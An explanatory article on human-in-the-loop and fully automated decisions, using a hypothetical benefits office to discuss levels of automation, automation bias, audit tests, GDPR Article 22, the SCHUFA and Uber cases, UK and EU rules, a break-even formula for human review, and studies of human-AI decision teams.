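# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated decisions: how people can understand, intervene in and correct them

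## Automated decisions and the roles a person can have in them

Automated decision-making means using software to make, or largely make, decisions about people. Banks use it to grant and refuse loans, employers to sift job applications, and governments to pay benefits, sort visa applications and choose which tax returns to audit. Some of these decisions take effect without anyone looking at the case. For others, an official, a doctor or a loan officer sees the software's output first and can change it. Engineers and lawyers call this having a "human in the loop", a phrase that covers many arrangements, including some in which the human has almost nothing to do.

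Automated decision-making includes both simple rules and machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the year's fortnights and treated a gap between that average and what the person reported as a debt. Many people with irregular work therefore received demands for money they did not owe. The Dutch tax authority looked for childcare-benefit fraud with a machine-learning system, which scores new cases by patterns in old ones instead of following rules written by an official. According to *AI under supervision* (2024), an essay from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, that system and its human overseers together produced discriminatory results, and over 20,000 parents received incorrect repayment demands.

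### One decision, from data to effect

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office suspends payments when it suspects fraud, and one of its claimants works part-time in a shop and declares her wages every month. A suspension has five steps, and a person could be involved in any of them.

1. Each night the software gathers data: the wages the claimant declared, the wages her employer reported, changes of address or bank account. A clerk could check here that the payroll record really belongs to her.
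2. A model turns the data into a score from 0 to 100, an estimate of how likely fraud is. An analyst could look into odd scores before they have any consequence.
3. The software compares the score with a threshold, which the office's managers have set at 80. A caseworker could read every file that lands above it and decide whether to suspend.
4. The software puts a stop on the next payment and sends a letter. A supervisor could watch the day's stops come in and cancel some of them, or halt the whole run, before payday.
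5. Payday comes, no money arrives, and the claimant misses her rent. From here on a person can only repair the damage: an appeals officer can restart the payments and send the arrears.

The people who chose the data, built the model and picked the number 80 shaped all five steps. Their choices affect every claim, although they don't judge any claims themselves.

A fully automated decision takes effect on a person without anyone having judged the case first. The suspension is one if nobody judges the claimant's case before step five. The caseworker at step three is a human in the loop if the payment cannot stop until she acts. The office may send her every claim above the threshold or only selected ones. The supervisor at step four is a human on the loop, because the system acts by itself while he watches and can stop it. HFES, the American professional society for human factors research,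 divides a supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. The appeals officer's role is review after the event. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) discusses having people decide only on appeal, as higher courts do. All these people are operators, meaning anyone who reviews, supervises or can stop the system's decisions.

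A suspension can be fully automated even when a supervisor is present. "On the loop" describes the overall arrangement, but whether a decision was fully automated depends on what happened in that claimant's case. If the supervisor sees 400 suspensions scroll past and opens three files, the other 397 claimants had fully automated decisions.

"Human in the loop" has several meanings, so anyone reading a policy or a contract should check which one it uses. The American law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular decision, including both the supervisor and a caseworker who approves everything unread. HIIG's definition is wider and also includes people who clean the training data. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds a "human in command", who decides how the system works at a high level. Whether a person is in the loop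 also depends on how the task is defined. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift. If its task is to move between floors, no human is in the loop, since lift operators are gone, but if the task includes choosing the floor, every passenger is.

The loop comes from control engineering, where a sensor measures the state of a machine, a controller responds, a motor moves something, and the sensor measures again. *Humanwashing* (2026) identifies a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues as possibly one of the earliest to extend such a loop through a person. The paper also distinguishes a control loop from an information loop, which is useful in offices too. An official who receives a list of yesterday's suspensions but cannot undo them is only in the information loop.

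### Levels and stages of automation

Many arrangements lie between a clerk with a paper file and a machine that nobody can stop. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), while working on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they did so because people at the time thought of systems as either automated or not. The table lists the levels in the form that later became standard and shows how each would apply in the benefits office.

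| Level | What the computer does | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | A caseworker reads the claim and decides alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | The screen lists pay, reduce, ask for papers, suspend, refer to investigators |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | The screen shows "ask for payslips" and "suspend" |
| 4 | Suggests one | The screen recommends "suspend" |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The payment stops once the caseworker clicks |
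| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The payment stops after 48 hours unless she objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The payment stops and she gets a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | She finds out if she looks up the claim |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it | Some stops produce a notice, others do not |
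| 10 | Acts and takes no account of the person | She gets no notice and has no control |

*Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) describes levels 1 to 4 as the machine supplying information and levels 7 to 10 as the machine acting autonomously. The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most to the claimant, because it reverses what happens when the caseworker does nothing. If she falls behind at level 5, payments continue, including some to fraudsters. If she falls behind at level 6, people's payments stop, and every suspension that takes effect because she never opened the file is a fully automated decision.

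*Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the scale was never meant as a design guide, though critics faulted it for not being one. The scale also runs along a single line, so more automation seems to mean less human control. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* contrasts it with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's 2022 framework, which treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a system can be high on both.

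A single number also doesn't show which stages of the process are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. In the benefits office, the software might fetch the payroll data and compute the score with no human involved, recommend a suspension, and then stop the payment and print the letter automatically once the caseworker agrees. The office would be highly automated at every stage except choosing what to do, where the software only makes a recommendation.

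There are good reasons to automate some stages more than others. No clerk could match a million payroll records in a night, so a machine gathers them. Weighing a late payslip against a family's rent is a different kind of task, and a mistake there does far more harm than fetching a record nobody uses. But even when a caseworker alone makes the decision, she relies on what the first two stages give her. If the payroll record belongs to another woman with the same name, the file will look like fraud, and a careful caseworker may well suspend the payment. Describing the whole process as "human-decided" would therefore be misleading, even though a person makes the decision at the third stage.

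### What the person is there for

We can know where a person sits in a decision process without knowing why she was put there. Crootof and colleagues list nine possible purposes for requiring a human, and found that policymakers who do so rarely state theirs.

The most familiar role is correction, which takes three forms. A caseworker may catch a plain error, such as counting another woman's wages. She may adjust a result that is right in general but wrong for this case, for example when the extra wages are real but are back pay from a dispute two years ago. Or she may counteract a bias, such as a model flagging people with foreign surnames more often. A closely related role is resilience, where a person takes over or shuts the system down when it breaks.

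Other purposes concern how the office treats the claimant, whether or not the result is accurate. A person can give reasons for a decision when the software provides none that a claimant could follow or accept. A person can also protect the claimant's dignity. The strong version of this argument is that letting a machine decide a serious matter treats someone as an object, and that a human decision-maker avoids this simply by being human. In the weaker version, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human helps by doing something, such as listening to the claimant's side. Someone who approved the machine's decisions without reviewing them would satisfy only the strong version, and it is hard to see how that would show the claimant respect.

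A person can also provide accountability, since somebody should answer for the decision. Holding the caseworker responsible is fair if she has the power, information and time to decide. If she has none of these, she takes the blame for a system she could not control. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang called a person in this position a "liability sponge".

Four purposes remain. A person may slow a process that runs dangerously fast, or act as the interface between the software and the public, like a clerk who types in the answers and explains the result. She may be a stand-in, there to show that somebody did something about the risks. Or she may be there to keep her job, which Crootof and colleagues call the "warm body" role. This last purpose is a current political issue in the United States. Bills that require a human in the loop have multiplied there, and Just Tech's *Co-opting or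 Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* describes how unions value them as protection against job loss. One that passed in Washington State in 2026 will require a physician to review certain algorithmic decisions. Such a law may also serve patients, but it is easy to defend jobs by arguing that people correct errors, and the two aims can conflict if the protected professionals make more mistakes than the software.

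The office has to settle the purpose before it designs the role, because each purpose calls for different powers. A reviewer who corrects errors must be able to change the result, while one who gives reasons needs to understand how the system reached it but could manage without the power to change it. Someone who is there only to absorb liability needs no powers at all. If the office hires five reviewers, gives each of them 90 seconds a file and an "approve" button, and decides later what they are for, it has created a stand-in role, and saying that the reviewers catch errors will not make the role corrective. The office also couldn't tell whether the arrangement works, because the test depends on the purpose. A fall in wrongful suspensions would show whether reviewers were correcting errors but reveal little about whether they were protecting people's dignity.

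Michigan's use of MIDAS, a system its unemployment agency used to detect fraud, illustrates the corrective purpose. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS flagged people, sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of them never checked, charged them with fraud and, if they didn't answer, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93 percent of these fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had been involved, 44 percent were wrong. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination.

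The 44 percent error rate is awful for people accused of fraud, but it does not show that the reviewers were careless. Suppose they received the same mix of cases as the machine, with 93 wrong accusations in every 100, and passed all seven sound ones. To end up at 44 percent, they would have had to stop roughly 87 of the 93 wrong ones. They may have received stronger cases to begin with, in which case they stopped a smaller share. Either way, a reviewer checking a very bad system can catch most of its errors and still send out many false accusations.

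### Trusting the system too much or too little

Correction fails if the operator does not really judge the case. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output and neglect evidence against it. It can lead to a wrong act, as when a caseworker approves a suspension although a payslip in the file explains the wages. It can also lead to an oversight, as when she misses an obvious forgery because the software raised no alarm. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley classed such over-reliance as "misuse". They used "disuse" for leaving automation off or ignoring it when it would help.

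Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which a person rejects or discounts a system's output even where it is more accurate than her own judgement, often after seeing the system make a mistake. A caseworker who remembers one humiliating false alarm may dismiss the next ten correct ones. FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 design standard from the American aviation regulator, notes that users find it harder to regain trust after a failure than to form it initially, but that higher trust is not always better, since users may then overlook errors. An operator needs to trust the system more in some cases than in others, which requires some idea of where it tends to go wrong.

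### Three kinds of feedback

She can hardly form that idea without feedback, a word that covers three different flows of information.

Feedback shows an operator what the system is doing and how her own decisions turned out. FAA guidance describes automation with poor feedback as "silent" and warns that its behaviour may surprise users. Even if it prints many notices, the system in the benefits office is silent in this sense when a caseworker approves suspensions for a year and never learns which ones were overturned on appeal.

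Feedback to the model returns outcomes and corrections to the software, where engineers can use them to retrain the model, rewrite a rule or move the threshold. An override is an operator's change to, or refusal of, a system's decision or recommendation. It changes one claimant's result but does not by itself provide this feedback, so the model stays the same.

People affected by a decision give feedback when they appeal, complain, phone or send in missing documents, and they often supply facts that both the software and the caseworker lacked. The claimant, for example, knows at once that she never worked at the warehouse on the payroll record. If she appeals, an officer can restore her payments that week. But unless someone also corrects the record match, the software can suspend them again the following month.

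## Telling whether a decision is fully automated

Whether anyone judged the claimant's case before her payment stopped is a question of fact, and organisations often get such facts wrong about their own processes. When the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, asked employers about automated recruitment tools, most believed the software only supported their managers' decisions. *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the ICO's resulting report, concludes that in practice employers were letting the software decide.

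### Four questions about one decision

An auditor can take a decision that has already taken effect, such as one suspension from last month, and ask four questions about it.

1. Who acted on this case before the decision took effect? The answer should be a name and a time. The people who built the model don't count, and neither does a clerk who only typed in the claimant's wages.
2. What information did that person use? A caseworker who opened the payslips could form her own view. One who saw only "score 86, suspend" could not.
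3. Could she have changed the result? She needed permission to refuse, a screen that let her do it, and enough time before payday.
4. How often do people in her position change the result? The office's log should show this, and if the office keeps no log, it has little evidence that anyone reviews anything.

Interviews and files will usually answer the first three questions, which establish whether the caseworker was able to judge the case. The fourth gives evidence about whether she did, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose it is wrong about 5 flags in every 100, and an attentive caseworker would catch half of its mistakes. She should then change about one file in 40, and the chance that she would change none of 200 files is roughly 0.6 percent. If the software is wrong only once in 1,000 flags, the same caseworker has a 90 percent chance of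 changing none of the 200. The auditor therefore needs some estimate of the error rate, perhaps from appeals, before treating a lack of overrides as evidence that the caseworker didn't judge the cases.

A high reversal rate can also mislead. A caseworker who reversed one in ten suspensions at random would have a high rate but help nobody. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, considers oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the decisions (EDPS, 2025), so her reviews would not count. That is a good standard for deciding whether a reviewer is worth having, but it works less well for sorting decisions into automated and human ones, because a caseworker who reads the whole file and reaches the wrong conclusion has still judged the case.

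### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, people's legal rights can depend on whether a decision is fully automated. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the official wording. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online loan application is a standard example of a similarly significant effect.

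The article allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them and sets suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, must meet stricter conditions. A benefits office would normally need an authorising law, because a claimant who depends on the payment can hardly refuse consent freely.

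Article 22 of the GDPR is worded as a right, but it is a prohibition that binds the organisation whether or not anyone invokes it. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), following the advice of its Advocate General.

The same case settled the harder question of where in a process the decision happens. Schufa is a private German agency that scores people's creditworthiness and passes the scores to banks and other businesses. Biber (2024) recounts in *Between Humans and Machines* that a person with a negative score asked the agency in 2018 how it had arrived at the result. Schufa explained only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret. If only the bank counted as making the decision, the applicant would be left without an explanation, because the bank could not explain the score and Schufa, which could, would not have decided anything. The Advocate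 General argued in March 2023 that reading "decision" this narrowly would leave a gap in people's protection.

The Court agreed in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. An auditor therefore has to look beyond the loan officer who signs the refusal. If the officer nearly always follows the score, the decision may have been made before the file reached her.

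The Court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. The German court that referred the case had reported that, in data protection authorities' experience, the score played the decisive role in lending. A caseworker who suspends 95 percent of the claims scored above 80 appears to rely on the score in a similar way, though she may have read every file and found that the software was right. If she suspends 60 percent, her decisions probably fall outside the ruling. Between those rates, it is uncertain whether the ruling applies, and the reasons she records for each case would matter a good deal.

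It is also unclear how Article 22 applies to a flag that leads only to an investigation. SyRI was a Dutch system that linked government data and reported people who seemed worth investigating for fraud. In 2020 the Hague District Court held that such a report had a significant effect on a person's private life but no legal effect. According to Biber, the court did not decide whether the report counted as an automated decision under the GDPR, because it could rule against the SyRI legislation on human rights grounds.

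Scoring has kept courts and regulators busy since. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated decision about them. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists three more cases:

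- Austria's regulator found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025.
- A German administrative court ordered Schufa to explain individual scores that November.
- A Berlin court upheld an order in August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also state that an organisation may fully automate a decision even if a human could have made it.

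### The Uber drivers

Uber's treatment of its European drivers has led to a court ruling about human reviewers who did too little, and to a very large fine for decisions that the regulator found involved no human.

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three judgments concerning the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It classed several of the platforms' processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, calculating fraud scores and deactivating the accounts of drivers suspected of fraud. Uber pointed to its human reviewers, but the court concluded that the human part in its deactivations was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". The court noted that Uber's own privacy statement described these deactivations as automated decisions, and that drivers received general messages that named no specific conduct. It also took into account that the company's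 Risk Team was in Kraków, Poland.

The wording of the messages seems the most useful of these facts to an auditor. Someone who has judged a case can normally say what the driver did, so a generic message suggests that nobody reviewed the case. The reviewers' location is weaker evidence, since a person in Kraków can read a file as well as a person in Amsterdam.

The court also refused to let Uber withhold relevant explanations as trade secrets (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). In October 2023, in a case about two drivers from Portugal and the United Kingdom, it found that Uber had not complied and ordered penalty payments of €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day.

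The fine resulted from a separate complaint that the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, made in 2020 to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL. It complained on behalf of Uber drivers, 171 of them by the Dutch authority's count. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of €824,990,000 for fully automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them.

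Uber's software flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete, and temporarily deactivated them. Low customer ratings also led to temporary deactivation, which became permanent if the ratings stayed low. The CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority classed all of these as automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was significant because deactivated drivers could not earn anything through Uber.

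Uber disputes the decision. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review. It denied ever having automated permanent deactivation, for low ratings or any other reason. It called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it added that it had dropped the policies in question years ago.

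Uber's denial about permanent deactivation is a dispute of fact. If Uber is right, the authority's most serious finding is wrong, but the finding about temporary suspensions is unaffected. Uber also says those suspensions were brief. That matters under Article 22 because it affects how badly they hurt drivers, but a short suspension can still be fully automated. The figure of 126 covers one year and one ground for deactivation, so it does not include drivers suspended for suspected fraud. It is mostly relevant to the size of the fine.

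Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision when the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the board of European data protection regulators, appeared on 8 October 2026. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land reports that by May 2026, close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been struck down or was under legal challenge.

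### "Meaningful human involvement" in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but later replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D. They took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of automated analysis of a person's data to evaluate them.

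The larger change is in what the law requires once a decision counts as fully automated. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British benefits office may now suspend payments automatically if it informs the claimant, lets her make representations, gives her access to a person who can intervene, and lets her contest the decision. Sensitive data is still restricted in much the old way, so if the decision draws on her medical records, the office needs either her explicit consent or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. Misclassifying a process can therefore lead to prohibited decisions in the EU, while in Britain it will more often mean that people go without safeguards they were owed.

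Article 22A does not define "meaningful" human involvement, but the regulator, the ICO, explains much of what it means in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A person should review every decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome. Spot checks are insufficient because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The reviewer should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and take the relevant data into account. The review must come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did.

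This is the most usable official account of the question, but it remains a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still listed the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. Article 22D also lets ministers specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement.

In a September 2026 report, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger protections in the UK GDPR and said that the mere presence of a human in the loop is not enough (summarised in UK Parliament, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), a post by a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, explains that the committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach a view that is not simply shaped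 by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers also need the practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's recommendations do not change the law. The government had two months to respond, and the deadline passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### The EU AI Act and California

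Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many of the systems used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. It is unusual for a law to mention this bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications.

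Article 14 does not determine whether a decision is fully automated. A supervisor on the loop may have the training, alertness to automation bias and working stop button that Article 14 calls for, and still not open most files. An office in the EU therefore has to check both laws separately, and should also check when Article 14 applies. The Act as adopted in 2024 would have applied it to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until December 2027.

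California's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 that define human involvement for businesses. The person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. Businesses already using such software for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The definition is close to the ICO's draft and to the first three audit questions. Like the European rules, it doesn't require any particular rate of overrides.

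### Three borderline processes

Suppose the benefits office sends every flag to a clerk, who can approve or refuse the suspension and has approved all 2,000 in the past year. She is formally a human in the loop, but under the ICO's draft and the Amsterdam court's reasoning, the suspensions are fully automated if she merely applies what the software recommends. By contrast, the ICO counts it as a human decision when a manager warns an employee about lateness after reviewing data from an automatic clocking-in system. The clerk and the manager may both act on a system's output, so the difference is whether they review the case first, and a review leaves few traces. The auditor can look at how long the clerk kept each file open, whether she opened the payslips, and whether the letters mention anything specific to the claimant. If appeals officers overturned 200 of her suspensions because of documents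 already in the file, it is hard to believe that she was judging the cases.

The second process is a filter. The office advertises a job, 600 people apply, and software ranks them by "fit". A manager reads the top 40 applications closely and hires one person. The other 560 applicants were rejected on their scores alone, even if the manager could have opened their files. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager with access to every candidate's answers concentrates on those the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated even though the manager clicked the button. The practice seems common. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff that the chapter cites, 37 percent said they automated rejections entirely.

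An employer can sometimes rightly say that people made the decision because they chose the criteria and the software only applied them. The draft guidance gives the example of a business choosing which payment cards to accept, where a person makes the decision and the machine carries it out. A filter that removes applicants without a required driving licence seems similar. A fit score is different because the software evaluates the applicant, even if a person sets the cut-off. Formulas are harder to classify. Officials wrote Robodebt's averaging rule, but the rule then produced conclusions about individual debts that no official had reached. The draft treats the analysis of personal information as the mark of a decision, so such a formula would probably fall within the law, though the boundary is not sharp.

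In the third process, the software suspends payments and an officer reviews the case three days later. If the money has already failed to arrive by then, the decision was fully automated, however careful the officer is. Her review is a valuable safeguard, but the draft guidance requires human involvement before the organisation applies the decision.

The answer is less clear when the stop takes effect only later. Suppose the software blocks a payment on the 10th, a caseworker judges the file on the 20th, and payday is the 28th. The claimant loses no money unless a person has decided that she should. But she may have received a letter on the 12th saying her benefit was suspended, and she may have borrowed money or given notice on her flat because of it. The draft does not settle whether the office "applied" the decision when it placed the block or when it failed to pay. The office can avoid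 the problem by holding back the block and the letter until the caseworker has decided.

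## Deciding whether a person should review, and which cases

If a benefits office has a caseworker judge every file before a decision takes effect, it makes no fully automated decisions and avoids the legal trouble they bring. But its claimants may get more wrong decisions than the software alone would have made, because caseworkers make mistakes as well as correct them. The outcome depends on how often the software is wrong and how well caseworkers can tell its mistakes from its correct decisions.

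### The break-even rule

Call the system's error rate e, the share of its decisions that are wrong. The catch rate, c, is the share of those wrong decisions that the operator corrects. The false reversal rate, r, is the share of the system's right decisions that she wrongly changes. Review removes c × e errors per case on average and adds r × (1 − e), so it lowers the total only if

c × e > r × (1 − e)

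Suppose the office decides 10,000 cases a month and the system gets 500 of them wrong, so e is 5 percent. The caseworkers catch half of the mistakes and wrongly change only 3 percent of the right decisions. If they review every case, they correct 250 errors but introduce 285 new ones (3 percent of 9,500), so the office ends the month with 535 errors instead of 500.

The caseworkers introduce more errors than they fix because the system's right decisions outnumber its wrong ones by 19 to 1. To break even, their catch rate (c) would have to be 19 times their false reversal rate (r), and it is only about 17 times. Their review helps only where the system's error rate is above r / (c + r), which is 5.7 percent.

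The condition gets harder to meet as the software improves. If the software were wrong in 1 percent of cases, a caseworker who caught half of its errors would have to overturn fewer than about one in 200 of its right decisions to reduce errors overall. When the software is very inaccurate, almost any reviewer helps. Michigan's MIDAS was wrong in 93 percent of its fully automated fraud findings, and at that rate a reviewer who decided each case by tossing a coin would have reduced the number of errors.

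The office can choose to review only some cases. Suppose the 2,000 cases where the system's confidence is lowest contain 300 of the 500 errors. The error rate in that group is 15 percent, well above break-even, while in the other 8,000 cases it is 2.5 percent, well below.

| Cases reviewed | Errors caught | Right decisions spoiled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| All 10,000 | 250 | 285 | 535 |
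| The 2,000 least certain | 150 | 51 | 401 |
| The other 8,000 | 100 | 234 | 634 |

This calculation assumes that c and r are the same in both groups, which may well be wrong. A file that is difficult for the software, perhaps because two payslips are missing, may be difficult for the caseworker too. If her catch rate on the uncertain files fell to 30 percent and her false reversal rate rose to 8 percent, reviewing them would leave 546 errors, more than with no review. On the other hand, she has a fifth as many files to read and could use the time saved to phone the claimant. The office needs separate figures for c and r in each group it might review.

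There is some evidence that reviewers are less likely to correct large errors than small ones. In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles. The students could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person. Some could adjust it, and their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate, although the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they changed it by less. The numbers won't carry over from students guessing test scores to a benefits office, but reviewers who behaved the same way there would be a poor safeguard against large errors.

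### When some mistakes cost more than others

A plain count of errors treats a missed rent payment and a fraudster's extra week of benefit as the same thing. Suppose that all 10,000 cases are proposed suspensions. Each system error is then a wrongful suspension, and each false reversal lets a fraudulent payment through. Let L be the harm from an error the system makes, M the harm from an error the reviewer introduces, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is worthwhile if

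c × e × L > r × (1 − e) × M + k

Suppose the office values the harm of a wrongful suspension at £800, counting rent arrears, borrowing and the work of undoing it. A fraudulent payment costs £200, and a review takes £5 of a caseworker's time. Among the 2,000 least certain cases, review prevents £60 of harm per case and causes about £5, so it is easily worth doing. Among the other 8,000, it prevents £10 and causes £5.85, and the difference of £4.15 doesn't quite cover the caseworker's time. An office that valued a wrongful suspension at £900 would review those cases too.

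When the system proposes a payment rather than a suspension, a caseworker who wrongly overrules it stops an honest person's money, while the system's own errors are fraudulent payments. Even if reviews were free, checking payments would do more good than harm only if the system's error rate exceeded 19 percent, compared with 1.5 percent for suspensions. An office that checks the same share of both is probably assigning many of its caseworkers to the wrong cases.

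The £800 is a value judgement about how much a claimant's missed rent matters. A minister worried about fraud would choose a lower figure than a welfare charity would. The managers who set the suspension threshold at 80 have already made a judgement of this kind, whether or not they wrote it down.

### What happens when people and AI decide together

Experimenters seldom report c and r, but many have compared how well people, AI, and the two together perform. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average performance divided by the spread of individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

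On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better when working alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled studies show how this can happen. The AI was right 73 percent of the time in both. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Since e was 27 percent in both tasks, the difference between the results with the AI came entirely from c and r. The people identifying birds must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes to get from 27 errors per hundred to 10. The people reading hotel reviews changed more of the AI's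 right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it.

Those experiments mostly predate generative AI. In October 2026 the same three researchers published an update covering only generative systems, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which draws on 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. As before, people with AI outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the studies also differed in many other ways, so the division of work may not be the cause. Gains over people working alone were larger when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

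The second of those figures is much less certain than the first. Only 171 of the comparisons, from 54 experiments, tested the AI by itself, and dropping eight outlying experiments shrinks the loss to −0.20. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI agent found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30, which supports the accuracy of the extraction but doesn't show whether the search missed any studies.

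A bigger problem for the benefits office is that these experiments rarely test having a person review only selected cases, as the office would. In more than 95 percent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person took the AI's input and made the final decision, which resembles reviewing all 10,000 files. Only three of the experiments fixed in advance which parts of the work would go to the person and which to the AI, and they showed a small gain that could easily be due to chance. The negative averages are therefore decent evidence against reviewing every file when the AI is stronger than the person, but very weak evidence about reviewing a well-chosen fifth.

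The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues randomly selected hearings in which the judge would see a recommendation and a risk score computed from nine facts about the person's age and criminal history. Their interim data cover 1,891 cases.

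Any such study has a problem of selective labels, meaning that outcome data exist only for cases treated in a certain way. Nobody can observe how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved if released on a signature. Randomisation solves this problem because the number of defendants who would behave well on release should be about the same in both groups. If the judges in one group released 20 more of these defendants, they must have demanded bail from 20 fewer. The researchers could therefore calculate the difference in error rates between the groups without knowing either group's error rate.

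They found no significant difference. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it in 76 percent of cases, but judges who didn't see it made the same choice in 70 percent, so the "acceptance rate" mostly reflected what the judges would have done unaided. The score alone would have done worse than the judges at predicting missed court dates and violent crime, largely because relying on it would have meant requiring bail too often. A large language model also did worse than the judges.

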